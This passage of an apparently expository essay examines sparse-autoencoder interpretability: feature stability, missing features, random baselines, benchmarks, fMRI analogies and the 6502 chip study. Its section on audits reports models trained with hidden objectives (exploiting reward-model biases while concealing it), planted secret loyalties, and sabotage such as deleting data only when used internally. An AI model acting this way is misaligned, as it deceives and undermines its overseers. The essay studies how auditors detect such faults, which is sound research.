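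|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

These figures are better than Paulo and Belrose's, perhaps because the dictionaries were smaller and two features needed only similar directions to count as a match. The Golden Gate Bridge feature comes from a ReLU SAE, the most stable type in the table. But Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries, and Anthropic's largest has about 250 times as many features as theirs.

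Removing unstable features did much less harm to the rebuilt activations and to GPT-2's predictions than removing stable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one. They used that ratio because unstable features are active less often. The word "substring" appeared in 39 percent of the descriptions of unstable features and 11 percent of those of stable ones, so unstable features seem to respond more often to fragments of words than to meanings.

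An SAE's unstable features were not simply noise, though, because they mostly lay in a lower-dimensional part of the activation space, and a different seed led to nearly the same part. Similarly, two people who each draw a pair of axes on a tabletop will probably choose different axes, but both pairs will lie on the same surface.

To test whether this could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 artificial concepts in a 32-dimensional space and confined 20 of them to a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In such a case the plane is a property of the network, but the particular directions within it come from the SAE. The researchers acknowledge that some unstable features in real models may have other causes.

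When a feature is stable, different SAEs have evidently learned the same feature. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that features with close neighbours were more likely to be stable, so a match might only be a nearby direction that responds to something else. But the activations of a stable feature and its match in another SAE typically had a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the next closest feature.

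Finding the same feature twice rules out chance, but the method could still have produced it. Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty, so a "starts with S" feature that doesn't activate on "short" could reappear with every seed. The share of stable features also depends on the settings. When Lim and colleagues raised the number of active features per token from 64 to 256, that share fell from 64 percent to 3 percent, partly because most features in the dictionary then never activated.

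### The missing London boroughs

Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. Templeton and colleagues searched for a feature for each borough by giving Claude the borough's name and having a language model describe the five features most active on the last token. A person then judged whether any description was specifically about that borough. Even in the 34M dictionary, they found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs.

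Whether a concept has a feature depends largely on how often it appears in the training text. An SAE has a limited number of features, and it reduces its average error most by using them for common concepts. Templeton and colleagues checked this with chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, using 100 to 200 names from each category. In all three dictionaries, a concept had about an even chance of having its own feature if it made up roughly one in *N* tokens, where *N* is the number of live features.

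For the largest dictionary, with 12 million live features, that means about one token in 12 million. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need about a billion live features, about 80 times as many. The researchers expect the amount of training text to grow in proportion, because an SAE probably needs a certain number of examples of a concept to learn it. The computation needed for training depends on the number of features multiplied by the amount of text, so it would rise about 7,000-fold.

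Claude may have a unit for every borough, with the SAE missing the rarer ones, or it may represent some boroughs only as combinations of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. If Claude represents Croydon in a similar way, it has no separate Croydon unit. A much larger dictionary might still produce a Croydon feature, for the same reason that it would produce one for blue squares. Counting features therefore can't distinguish these possibilities. The link with frequency can't either, because the SAE's training text was very similar to Claude's own, so rarity may have affected what Claude learned as well as what the SAE learned.

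Allowing more features to be active at once doesn't solve the problem of rare concepts, and may make it worse. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features in TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2 stay active when a text is paraphrased. When the number of features allowed per token rose from 32 to 128, the SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately, but the chance that a rare feature would stay active after a paraphrase fell from 65 to 50 percent. With more features allowed, the cut-off falls among many features with nearly equal scores, so a small change in wording can push one of them out. "Rare" here means active between 0.5 and 5 percent of the time, far more often than any feature for a London borough would be.

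### Random networks and random dictionaries

A network with random weights is a natural baseline for an SAE because it has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of several sizes and on copies with the weights replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model describe them. The language model then used each description to judge whether the right words were marked in new examples.

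The scores for trained and random networks were often similar, especially for the larger models. To check the test itself, the researchers also fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, and the scores fell to near chance, as they should.

Random networks can do well because they still preserve information about their input. They process a given word in the same way each time, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word, and a language model can describe the feature correctly. The features from random networks tended to respond to only one or a few different tokens, while features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, which suggests more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues argue that a high average score doesn't prove that the features reflect anything the model learned, but given this difference, they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from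 trained models.

In a more demanding test, the Golden Gate Bridge feature responded to the bridge's Greek and Vietnamese names and to photographs of it. Nothing in a random network would connect these inputs, so the feature must reflect something Claude learned.

Stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones much better than descriptions do. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a random GPT-2, a control they named after a brain-scan study of a dead salmon. The share of stable features fell sharply, but feature descriptions could still score highly.

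Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for weaknesses in the SAE rather than the network. They began by making up activations from 3,200 known concepts, each with a random direction in 100 dimensions and about 20 present at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features and level of sparsity. When all concepts were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9 percent of them. Three other types recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 percent of the variance. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, the TopK SAE recovered 43 percent and the others 7 to 9 percent. Nearly all the recovered concepts were among the most common.

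This test is harder than the real task in at least one way. In 100 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.1, so 19 other concepts would shift the reading for a concept of strength 1 by about 0.44. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, 160 active features with random directions would shift it by only about 0.26. Still, the TopK SAE's success shows that the information was there to recover. The other three SAEs failed even though they rebuilt the activations about as well as SAEs often do. So an SAE can explain a good share of the variance without finding the right directions.

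Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma with part of each SAE held at or near its random starting values. In one version they fixed the features' directions, and in another the encoder weights, which largely determine what each feature responds to. In a third, the directions could move, but only as long as they kept an overlap of at least 0.8 with where they started. These restricted SAEs did nearly as well as ordinary ones:

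| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Score for descriptions of features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The restricted SAEs were less random than they sound. A direction that keeps an overlap of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach an overlap of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that starting direction, whereas random directions in this space overlap by only about 0.02. When the directions were fixed, the encoder could still learn what each feature should respond to. The comparison therefore shows that these four measures don't separate a good dictionary from a severely restricted one, but it doesn't show that ordinary SAEs learn nothing. The score for descriptions is the least surprising, since people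 found patterns in the top sentences for random directions in BERT about as often as in those for its neurons.

### Known and unknown concepts

An SAE's list of features could be partly arbitrary and still be useful. Researchers often test this usefulness by comparing SAEs with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to detect one chosen concept directly from a model's activations. Chanin and colleagues trained a probe for each letter of the alphabet and compared it with the SAE feature that matched it best. The SAEs' performance varied widely, but none identified the first letter of a word as well as the probes did.

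In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues made a much broader comparison across 113 datasets, including cases where SAEs might be expected to help because there were few labelled examples or some labels were wrong. They found no consistent advantage from SAEs. SAEs did seem to help in one set-up, where the classifier combined information from all the tokens in a text. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), that advantage shrank when ordinary probes could do the same.

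The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that SAEs did worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Korznikov and colleagues cite this work and *AxBench*, in which SAE features steered worse than simpler methods, as evidence that SAEs underperform in practical applications.

These comparisons favour probes in one respect, because a probe learns from labels for the concept it is tested on, while an SAE learns all its features without labels. The results are still relevant to someone who has the labels and wants the best detector. They also bear on whether the features belong to the network. If a probe detects a concept well and no feature does, the information is in the activations, but the SAE has not learned a separate direction for it.

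The main defence of SAEs is that known concepts are the wrong test of them. Kenny Peng and colleagues make this argument in a 2025 paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. Someone must think of a concept before training a probe for it, but an SAE can find features for concepts nobody had thought of, such as base64 that encodes readable text.

This is a good defence of SAEs as a source of ideas. A researcher can check each suggestion by other means, so it matters less if another seed would have produced a different list. But it doesn't justify drawing conclusions from a feature's absence. If a safety team searched a dictionary for a dangerous concept and found nothing, the model could still represent that concept, just as Claude can name London boroughs for which no feature was found.

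### What the benchmarks can measure

Newer types of SAE might avoid some of these problems, but researchers have trouble telling which ones are better. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited the measures of overall quality in SAEBench, the standard set of tests, by repeating them with different seeds, applying them to SAEs at many points in training, and comparing some of them with the right answers on synthetic data.

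Two measures did badly. Both involve removing features linked to one concept and checking whether the effect is limited to that concept. At some settings, their scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The most reliable measure was a version of Kantamneni and colleagues' test with 113 datasets, but even this did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs.

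Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, with three seeds for each version. He could confidently distinguish the versions on only seven of 34 scores, and four of those seven measured only how well the SAE rebuilt the activations. On several of the other scores, a different version scored best with each seed. A small improvement reported from a single training run may therefore be due to luck.

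Average scores can also hide which features are hard to understand. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that most tests count every feature equally, although a few features account for much of the activity. In the typical SAE they examined, the ten most frequently active features made up 7.8 percent of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs more than 30 percent. The features that contributed most were systematically harder to interpret and more likely to duplicate one another. A dictionary can therefore have thousands of clear features and still leave much of the model's activity unexplained.

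In an October 2026 survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about SAEs to the studies' different goals. One study removed information about language from a model's representations so that a search would match texts by meaning, regardless of their language. Another strengthened the same kind of information to make a model answer in a chosen language. In the second study, a simple difference between average activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for a similar method that used SAE features. But the two methods worked best in different layers, so the SAE may not explain the whole gap.

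The survey also classes selected examples of changed behaviour as weak evidence that a method can control a model, and a targeted intervention with the predicted effect as moderate evidence that a feature plays a part in the model's normal computation. By these standards, Golden Gate Claude is weak evidence of control and moderate evidence that Claude uses the bridge feature. Stronger evidence would have to rule out that the intervention works by a route the model doesn't normally use.

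Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues constructed an example of this. They intervened along a direction with two parts. One part varied with the concept but had no effect on the output, and the other could affect the output but was normally inactive. Changing the activations along the combined direction passed information from the first part to the second and altered the model's answer, although the two parts had no such connection in normal use. The opposite mistake is also possible, because switching off a feature that a network uses may change nothing if the network has other routes to the same answer.

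## Brain scans as a model for reading AI systems

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares neurons found in early image networks to the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron, a concept cell. He likens adjusting a feature, the method used to make Golden Gate Claude, to "zapping a precise part of someone's brain". He wants this research to lead to an "MRI for AI" that could look inside a model and diagnose its faults.

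Amodei imagines a scan that works like a medical check-up and would very probably find a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to lie or to seek power. Developers would scan a model, use training to treat whatever they found, and scan it again, as a doctor might track a disease. Amodei thinks behaviour alone is a poor guide to deception, because a deceptive model's behaviour can't be trusted. He compares it to asking people whether they are terrorists, where the answers might reveal something but nobody would rely on them.

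The comparison with medicine mixes two kinds of scan. Doctors mainly use MRI to picture the structure of organs, as Logothetis explains in *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI* (2008). A structural image can show a tumour, which a surgeon can then confirm. Functional MRI (fMRI), which neuroscientists use to study the mind, tracks activity. An SAE's features are more like fMRI, because they show what is active while the system works. But fMRI is a less encouraging model than structural MRI, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which applies lessons from brain scanning to AI, cites criticism that fMRI has had little clinical relevance.

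### What functional MRI measures

Active neurons use oxygen, and the body responds by sending more fresh blood than they need. This raises the oxygen level of the blood in that part of the brain, which slightly changes the local magnetic field, and an fMRI scanner detects the change. *fMRI Beyond the Clinic* describes a typical experiment from the early 2000s, in which a person lies still for thirty seconds, performs a task for thirty seconds, and lies still again. Software then compares the signal during the task with the signal at rest.

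It does this separately for each voxel, the smallest volume the scanner can distinguish. According to *fMRI Beyond the Clinic*, a voxel was then about the size of a grain of rice, and a typical brain contained about 150,000 of them. Estimates of how many neurons a voxel contains differ widely. *Gene transcription profiles associated with inter-modular hubs and connection distance* gives 1 to 2 million "neurons and other cells" for a single cubic millimetre. That looks far too high, because Logothetis puts the whole cortex at about 10 billion neurons, or only about 67,000 for each of the 150,000 voxels. Even on the lower figure, a voxel's signal reflects the combined activity of tens of thousands of cells, and it changes too slowly to show individual spikes.

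The wires in epilepsy patients, by contrast, pick up the spikes of single cells. An fMRI scan would almost certainly miss the cells detected this way. Waydo and colleagues estimate that about 0.54 percent of neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to a typical picture. If those neurons are scattered at random, about 360 neurons in a voxel of 67,000 would respond to Jennifer Aniston and about as many to Halle Berry, so the voxel's signal would be nearly the same for both. *Functional MRI of Auditory Responses in the Zebra Finch Forebrain* states that fMRI can detect selectivity only if many neurons with the same preference sit close together. They do in the face areas of the fusiform gyrus, but concept cells probably aren't clustered this way.

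An SAE is closer to single-cell recording than to fMRI in this respect, because it receives every number in the residual stream at each token, without averaging neighbours together, and looks for patterns across them. Its nearest counterpart in neuroscience is a program that reads categories from the joint activity of many recorded cells, although such programs usually learn from labelled examples. Like fMRI, an SAE surveys a large system without the researcher having to choose a few cells in advance. An fMRI voxel blurs together cells that are close to each other, while an SAE leaves out whatever its dictionary doesn't cover.

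### Where AI researchers have the advantage

AI researchers can read every unit in a model, repeat a run exactly, change any part of the model, and copy activations from one run into another. He and colleagues point out that copying activity in this way is often technically infeasible in a brain. Even simpler interventions, such as magnetic stimulation through the skull, can have side effects that researchers don't observe.

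AI researchers can also build null models by replacing all of a network's weights with random numbers, randomising only some layers, or using a copy from partway through training. Nobody can do this to a person. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that many such controls require little computation, and that some need no more than running the model once.

These advantages let researchers avoid many of the practical problems of neuroscience. Mistakes in reasoning from the data are harder to avoid, and neuroscientists have had decades to discover some of the most common ones.

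### A salmon in the scanner

In 2009, Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead Atlantic salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations, in blocks of four with rests in between. They asked the salmon to judge which emotion each person was feeling. As they report in *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, they compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during the rests and found a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column.

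The false result came from the number of tests. Bennett and colleagues counted a voxel as active if noise alone would produce such a strong result less than one time in a thousand. A typical scan has 130,000 voxels, so about 130 would pass this test from noise alone. They also required at least three active voxels next to each other, as many published studies did, but this did not remove the false result.

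Researchers commonly correct for the number of tests in one of two ways. The first method limits the chance of even one false positive in the whole scan. Its simplest version divides the threshold by the number of tests, so keeping that chance to 5 percent across 130,000 voxels requires a threshold of about 0.0000004 for each voxel. This is often too strict, because neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together. The second method limits the share of reported voxels that are false positives. With either correction, the salmon had no active voxels, even when the researchers relaxed the limits to 25 percent.

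Scanner software already offered these corrections, but many researchers didn't use them. In the journal *NeuroImage*, 74 percent of the relevant articles from 2008 used them, but at one conference poster session, only nine of 42 presenters did.

A dictionary of features needs the same care. Suppose a researcher looks for features that are more active in a model's deceptive answers than in its honest ones, and tests all 12 million live features in Anthropic's largest dictionary. At the threshold used on the salmon, about 12,000 would pass by chance, and some of those would probably have labels that sound relevant. Bennett and colleagues also warn against selecting voxels because they correlate strongly with something and then reporting the strength of that correlation from the same data. The reported correlation will be too high, because some voxels will have been selected partly by chance.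 A researcher who finds a promising feature should therefore test it on new text.

### The salmon test applied to BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a version of BERT whose weights are all random. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged its activations over each sentence. In every layer, they checked whether the main ways the activations varied were correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. Without a correction for the number of tests, some of these correlations were statistically significant. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment from the activations better than chance.

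Only the first of these results closely resembles the salmon result. The correlations were weak, and according to the paper, a standard correction would probably remove them. The probe succeeded because information about the words survives in the activations, which is also why SAEs can find describable features in random networks. The salmon's brain contained no information about the photographs.

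Correcting for the number of tests can't solve this second problem, so the paper compares the trained model with random ones. Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to *B* random copies, and count the number of copies, *k*, that score at least as well as the trained network. The *p*-value, which says how surprising the trained network's score would be if training had made no difference, is:

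*p* = (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1)

If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network, *p* is 1/21, or 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 100 copies, *p* can be as low as 0.0099.

The researchers used 100 random copies of BERT in each of three experiments. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted sentiment much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random copies.

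The third experiment, on geography, used the language model Pythia 160M. Even before the first layer, the numbers representing place names accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in the places' latitude and longitude. After a pass through random layers, that fell to about 38 percent. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was far too large to be due to chance.

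These results don't show that BERT ignores sentiment. A probe can get a lot of information about sentiment from the words themselves, which makes it hard to tell what the layers add.

The paper distinguishes four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the seed, the data or the settings, or the researchers ran many tests without a correction.
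- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. This could happen if a concept needs several dimensions and the researchers allow only single directions.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, researchers find that a probe can read a concept from the activations, and report that the network computes it.

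Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparisons with random networks catch many of the mismatches. The paper describes non-identifiability as the deepest problem and illustrates it with a tiny network. The network copies its input, which is 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The output stays correct if a researcher switches off either unit, so A alone and B alone each seem to explain everything. These two explanations are equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't decide between them.

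If the researcher instead sets A to 1 when the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which refutes the explanation that only B matters. Setting B to 1 likewise refutes the explanation that only A matters. A real network may have many more routes to the same output, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions will separate them.

### From an active region to a state of mind

Neuroscientists often see activity in a brain region and conclude that the person was engaged in whatever that region is known for. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Russell Poldrack calls this reverse inference. Experiments usually show that a region is active when people do a certain thing. Activity in the region proves that someone is doing that thing only if nothing else activates it. One of his examples is a study in which rats showed more activity in the striatum,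 a region involved in reward, when suckling their pups than when receiving cocaine. The researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

Poldrack measured how much such an inference is worth for Broca's area, which is well known for its role in language. He used a database of 3,222 experimental comparisons:

| | Language | Not language |
|---|---|---|
| Area active | 166 | 199 |
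| Area not active | 703 | 2,154 |

The area was active in 19 percent of the language comparisons and 8.5 percent of the others, so activity is about 2.3 times as likely when language is involved. By a common convention, a ratio below 3 is weak evidence. Someone who starts 50 percent sure that a task involves language should be 69 percent sure after seeing the area active. The conclusion also depends on that initial estimate. Only 27 percent of the comparisons in the database involved language, and fewer than half of the 365 comparisons in which the area was active did.

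The same arithmetic applies to a feature labelled "deception". Suppose, hypothetically, that it is active in 90 percent of a model's deceptive answers and 1 percent of its honest ones. The ratio is 90, which is far stronger evidence than Broca's area provides. But if the model deceives in only one answer in 1,000, then 100,000 answers will include 100 deceptive ones and 99,900 honest ones. The feature will be active in 90 of the deceptive answers and 999 of the honest ones, so only about 8 percent of the answers it flags will be deceptive. If one answer in ten were deceptive, the figure would be 91 percent. For half the flagged answers to be deceptive when deception is as rare as one in 1,000, the feature would have to be active in fewer than one in 1,000 honest answers.

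Features have an advantage over brain regions here. When Poldrack looked at a smaller part of Broca's area, a cube 4 millimetres wide instead of 20, the ratio rose from 2.3 to 4.5. A feature can be far more selective than any voxel, as the Arabic feature was when strongly active. Researchers can also measure how often a feature is active in both kinds of text if they can tell the two apart, which is easy for Arabic. For deception, they need examples in which they already know that the model was being deceptive, which is what the scan is supposed to help them find out.

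Evidence from brains is a weak guide to reading AI systems. He and colleagues note that parts of the prefrontal cortex are active when people deceive, but researchers still debate whether this activity causes deception. Likewise, a "deception" feature could be active because the model is processing a story about a con artist, classifying the user's statement as a possible lie, or checking its own answer for honesty.

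Changing the feature would help narrow this down but wouldn't settle it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) separate three questions that are easy to confuse: whether a system contains some information, whether it uses that information, and what part the information plays. In human vision, researchers can read an object's category from activity in many brain areas, but activity in only some of them predicts how people categorise the object. In zebra finches, temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing immediately, yet the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing seems to disturb other regions too, so its effect is a poor guide to what the silenced region does.

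If a model becomes more honest when researchers turn the "deception" feature down, the feature matters to deception in some way. Hu and colleagues suggest stating exactly what a component is supposed to do and testing the predictions that follow. For example, if the feature represents the model's own intention to deceive, it should become active before the model makes a false statement and stay inactive when the model merely reads about a fraud. A feature for the topic of deception should be active during the reading too.

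### A microprocessor whose workings were known

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understood completely and that was used in early home computers such as the Apple I. Other researchers had photographed the chip and reconstructed all of its 3,510 transistors and their connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly. Like AI researchers, they could read and alter every part. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours.

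They first removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Removing any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any of another 1,565 had no effect. The other 385 affected some games but not others, because they carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need at that stage and another did not. A naive researcher might wrongly conclude that they had found a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

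Jonas and Kording then treated a transistor switching on as a spike. The activity of a few transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, much as a neuron might seem tuned to brightness. But none of those they highlighted was directly involved in setting that brightness. They also averaged activity over small areas of the chip, as fMRI does with brain tissue. The averages had rhythms that looked much like a brain's, but these were by-products that revealed little about how the chip worked. A statistical method for tracing influence between areas got some connections right and missed others. In *Pitfall*, it missed the obvious influence of the accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, on the chip's other registers.

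The analysis most like an SAE described the activity of all the transistors as a sum of six patterns. One pattern matched the chip's clock signal, and another matched the signal that switches it between reading from memory and writing to it. Both are real and important parts of the chip, and the method found them without labels, but they don't explain how the chip computes.

An engineer would explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers to a unit that performs arithmetic. That unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the analyses recovered this hierarchy. Even an accurate list of an AI system's features could also fail to show how they work together. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to address this by tracing how features affect one another. In one of Amodei's examples, a question about the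 capital of the state that contains Dallas activates a feature for Dallas, which activates one for Texas, and "Texas" together with "capital" leads to "Austin".

The chip is an imperfect stand-in for a brain or an AI model, because people designed it and its parts are far less redundant than neurons. Jonas and Kording also recorded it only while the games were starting up, and they admit that the lesions might have been more informative if the chip had repeated one simple operation. AI researchers can choose their inputs much more freely. Still, the study is a strong argument that complete data and control are not enough to explain a system.

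### Audits of models with planted faults

Jonas and Kording recommended testing methods on systems whose workings are known. AI researchers can create a partly known system by planting a fault in a model. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective and had four research teams investigate it without telling them what the objective was.

The objective involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and often have biases that it can exploit. According to *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, the model read made-up documents about 52 such biases, then learned to exploit 47 of them in training that also penalised it for admitting this. The researchers held back the other five as a test. The model exploited those too, so it seems to have learned to do whatever it believed reward models score highly.

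Three of the four teams discovered the objective. This is an impressive audit result, but it is only limited evidence that SAEs can work like a brain scan, because the teams could also use behavioural tests and analyse the training data. A team could find the answer in the training documents without looking inside the model. Amodei says some of the teams used interpretability tools productively, but they might have succeeded without them.

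Later projects make such comparisons easier. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a version of the model that anyone can study. In March 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours, such as flattering deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty. The models don't disclose these behaviours when asked. Researchers choose which tools an AI agent uses to audit the models, so they can compare its results with and without a particular tool.

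Anthropic has also tested its own audits on three models trained to sabotage the company, for example by deleting data or breaking code. The models mostly did this only when used internally at Anthropic. They weren't trained to hide the sabotage from auditors, so the test is easier than the case that worries Amodei most, a model that conceals its aims.

Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Researchers can plant faults in models and measure how often a method finds them. To measure false alarms, they also need to test the method on models with nothing planted in them, which would serve as controls, like the dead salmon. Neither test covers faults that arise in ordinary training and that nobody has thought to plant.

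Incomplete dictionaries are another obstacle. Amodei writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. The 30 million figure seems to include dead features in the largest dictionary. That dictionary's 12 million live features would cover only about 1 percent of a billion concepts.

Amodei's forecast was more cautious than the company's goal. He would bet strongly on a reliable MRI for AI within five to ten years of the essay, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, years before a scan could check them. Even so, he advised governments not to require such scans yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should make companies do. He suggested instead requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability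 to test models before release.

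## What the feature shows about understanding

The Golden Gate Bridge feature raises two easily confused questions about understanding, whether Claude 3 Sonnet understands the bridge and whether researchers understand Claude. The answers can differ, since people understood bridges long before anyone had seen a neuron, and engineers completely understand the 6502 chip although it understands nothing about *Donkey Kong*.

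### What having a concept might require

Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a concept. Common proposals are that someone must be able to recognise instances of it, draw inferences from it and combine it with other concepts, and that the concept must be connected to the world in the right way.

The feature is better evidence of recognition than of other kinds of understanding. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat the ability to connect different appearances of one thing as the most basic form of understanding. The bridge can appear in a model's input as a name, a nickname, a photograph or "San Francisco's most famous landmark", and the model predicts text better if it treats all of these as the same thing. The feature responds to the bridge's name in several languages and to pictures of it. Beckmann and Queloz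 also call this response reliable, but Anthropic published no figure for how often the feature fails to respond to the bridge, so the evidence doesn't support that claim.

The evidence about inference is thinner. Someone who has the concept of a bachelor knows that bachelors are unmarried, and someone who knows the Golden Gate Bridge can say what city it is in. Beckmann and Queloz explain how a network could store such links. If a layer's weights connect the direction for the bridge to directions for "in San Francisco" and "opened in 1937", the layer adds those two directions whenever the bridge direction is active. Their example is invented, but they cite experiments on other facts that support this account of how models recall them. Golden Gate Claude's talk of tolls and suspension cables is indirect evidence that the later layers link the direction to facts about the bridge. But recalling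 associated facts is only a small part of inference. A person who hears that the bridge is closed can work out that drivers will need another route, and the steered replies don't show whether the feature helps Claude do that.

Combining concepts takes more than activating them together. "A green bus crossed the Golden Gate Bridge" and "a bus crossed the green Golden Gate Bridge" would probably activate the same features for green, buses and the bridge, but the model also has to track which thing is green. Beckmann and Queloz describe part of the mechanism. Attention, the part of each layer that moves information between tokens, can bring "Golden Gate" to the token "Bridge", and the rest of the layer can then combine the two. They also suggest that a feature for the year 1900 could suppress the link between the bridge and San Francisco, since the bridge did not exist yet, but they know of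 no test of this.

Ronge and colleagues adopt a narrower definition from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben, which does not refer to the world outside the model. Under this definition, a part of a network represents a concept if it is active on instances of the concept and if changing that part changes the concept's role in the network's predictions. In Freiesleben's example, a part represents addition if it is active whenever the network adds and the network cannot add without it.

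### Features for code errors and addition

Two code features in Claude 3 Sonnet allow stricter tests than the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. Templeton and colleagues looked at code because a statement about a computer program is usually either right or wrong.

The researchers gave Claude a short Python function with the variable "right" misspelled as "rihgt". One feature was active almost continuously from the misspelling onwards. It was also active on the same mistake in C and Scheme, on false assertions such as 1 == 2, and on programs that ended with a failure code. Another program that activated it called a function to print a message −1 times. Python accepts this and prints nothing, so the feature seems to respond to code that looks wrong, whether or not it would produce an error message.

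Turning this feature up made Claude predict an error in a correct program, and turning it far down made Claude ignore a real one. In the error message it invented, Claude claimed that Python cannot add two whole numbers, which is false. The feature apparently made Claude conclude that something was wrong without giving it a sensible reason. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many other features represent particular kinds of error.

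The second feature responds to functions that add. The researchers tested it with a function called "bar" that does no arithmetic itself but calls another function. In one program, "bar" calls "foo", which adds, and the feature was active on "bar". In the other, "foo" still adds, but "bar" calls "goo", which multiplies, and the feature was inactive on "bar". A feature that responded to any nearby plus sign would have been active in both cases. To tell them apart, Claude had to combine information about which function "bar" calls and what that function does, then make a small inference about what "bar" does.

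The feature also seems to matter when Claude does ordinary addition. When Claude evaluated a program with an adding function, this feature was among the ten with the highest attribution, or estimated effect on the answer. Turning it up on a multiplication program made Claude give the sum instead. These results come close to meeting Freiesleben's definition, although estimating the effect of removing the feature is weaker evidence than removing it and finding that Claude can't add. A handful of short programs is also too few to show how often the feature responds correctly.

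### The case for understanding and the grounding objection

Beckmann and Queloz argue that understanding consists mainly in grasping connections, and they distinguish three levels. At the first, a model connects different appearances of one thing; at the second, it learns facts that connect things to each other; and at the third, it finds a principle that connects many facts. The bridge feature is their main example of the first level. It responds to many descriptions and pictures of the bridge, its strongest activations are specific to the bridge, and changing it changes what Claude writes. They conclude that Claude has a "functional analogue" of conceptual understanding, which is a more modest claim than saying it understands bridges as people do.

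Beckmann and Queloz also consider the requirement that a concept can be applied wrongly. On one theory, a state inside a system represents the bridge if it has the function of doing so, and activating it for something else is an error. Training could supply such functions, because it keeps the internal states that help a model predict. Beckmann and Queloz connect this with the steered Claude's claim to be the bridge. This is an odd example, since the researchers who steered Claude forced the mistake. A better example would be the feature responding strongly to a picture of the similar red suspension bridge in Lisbon, because Claude would make that error without being steered.

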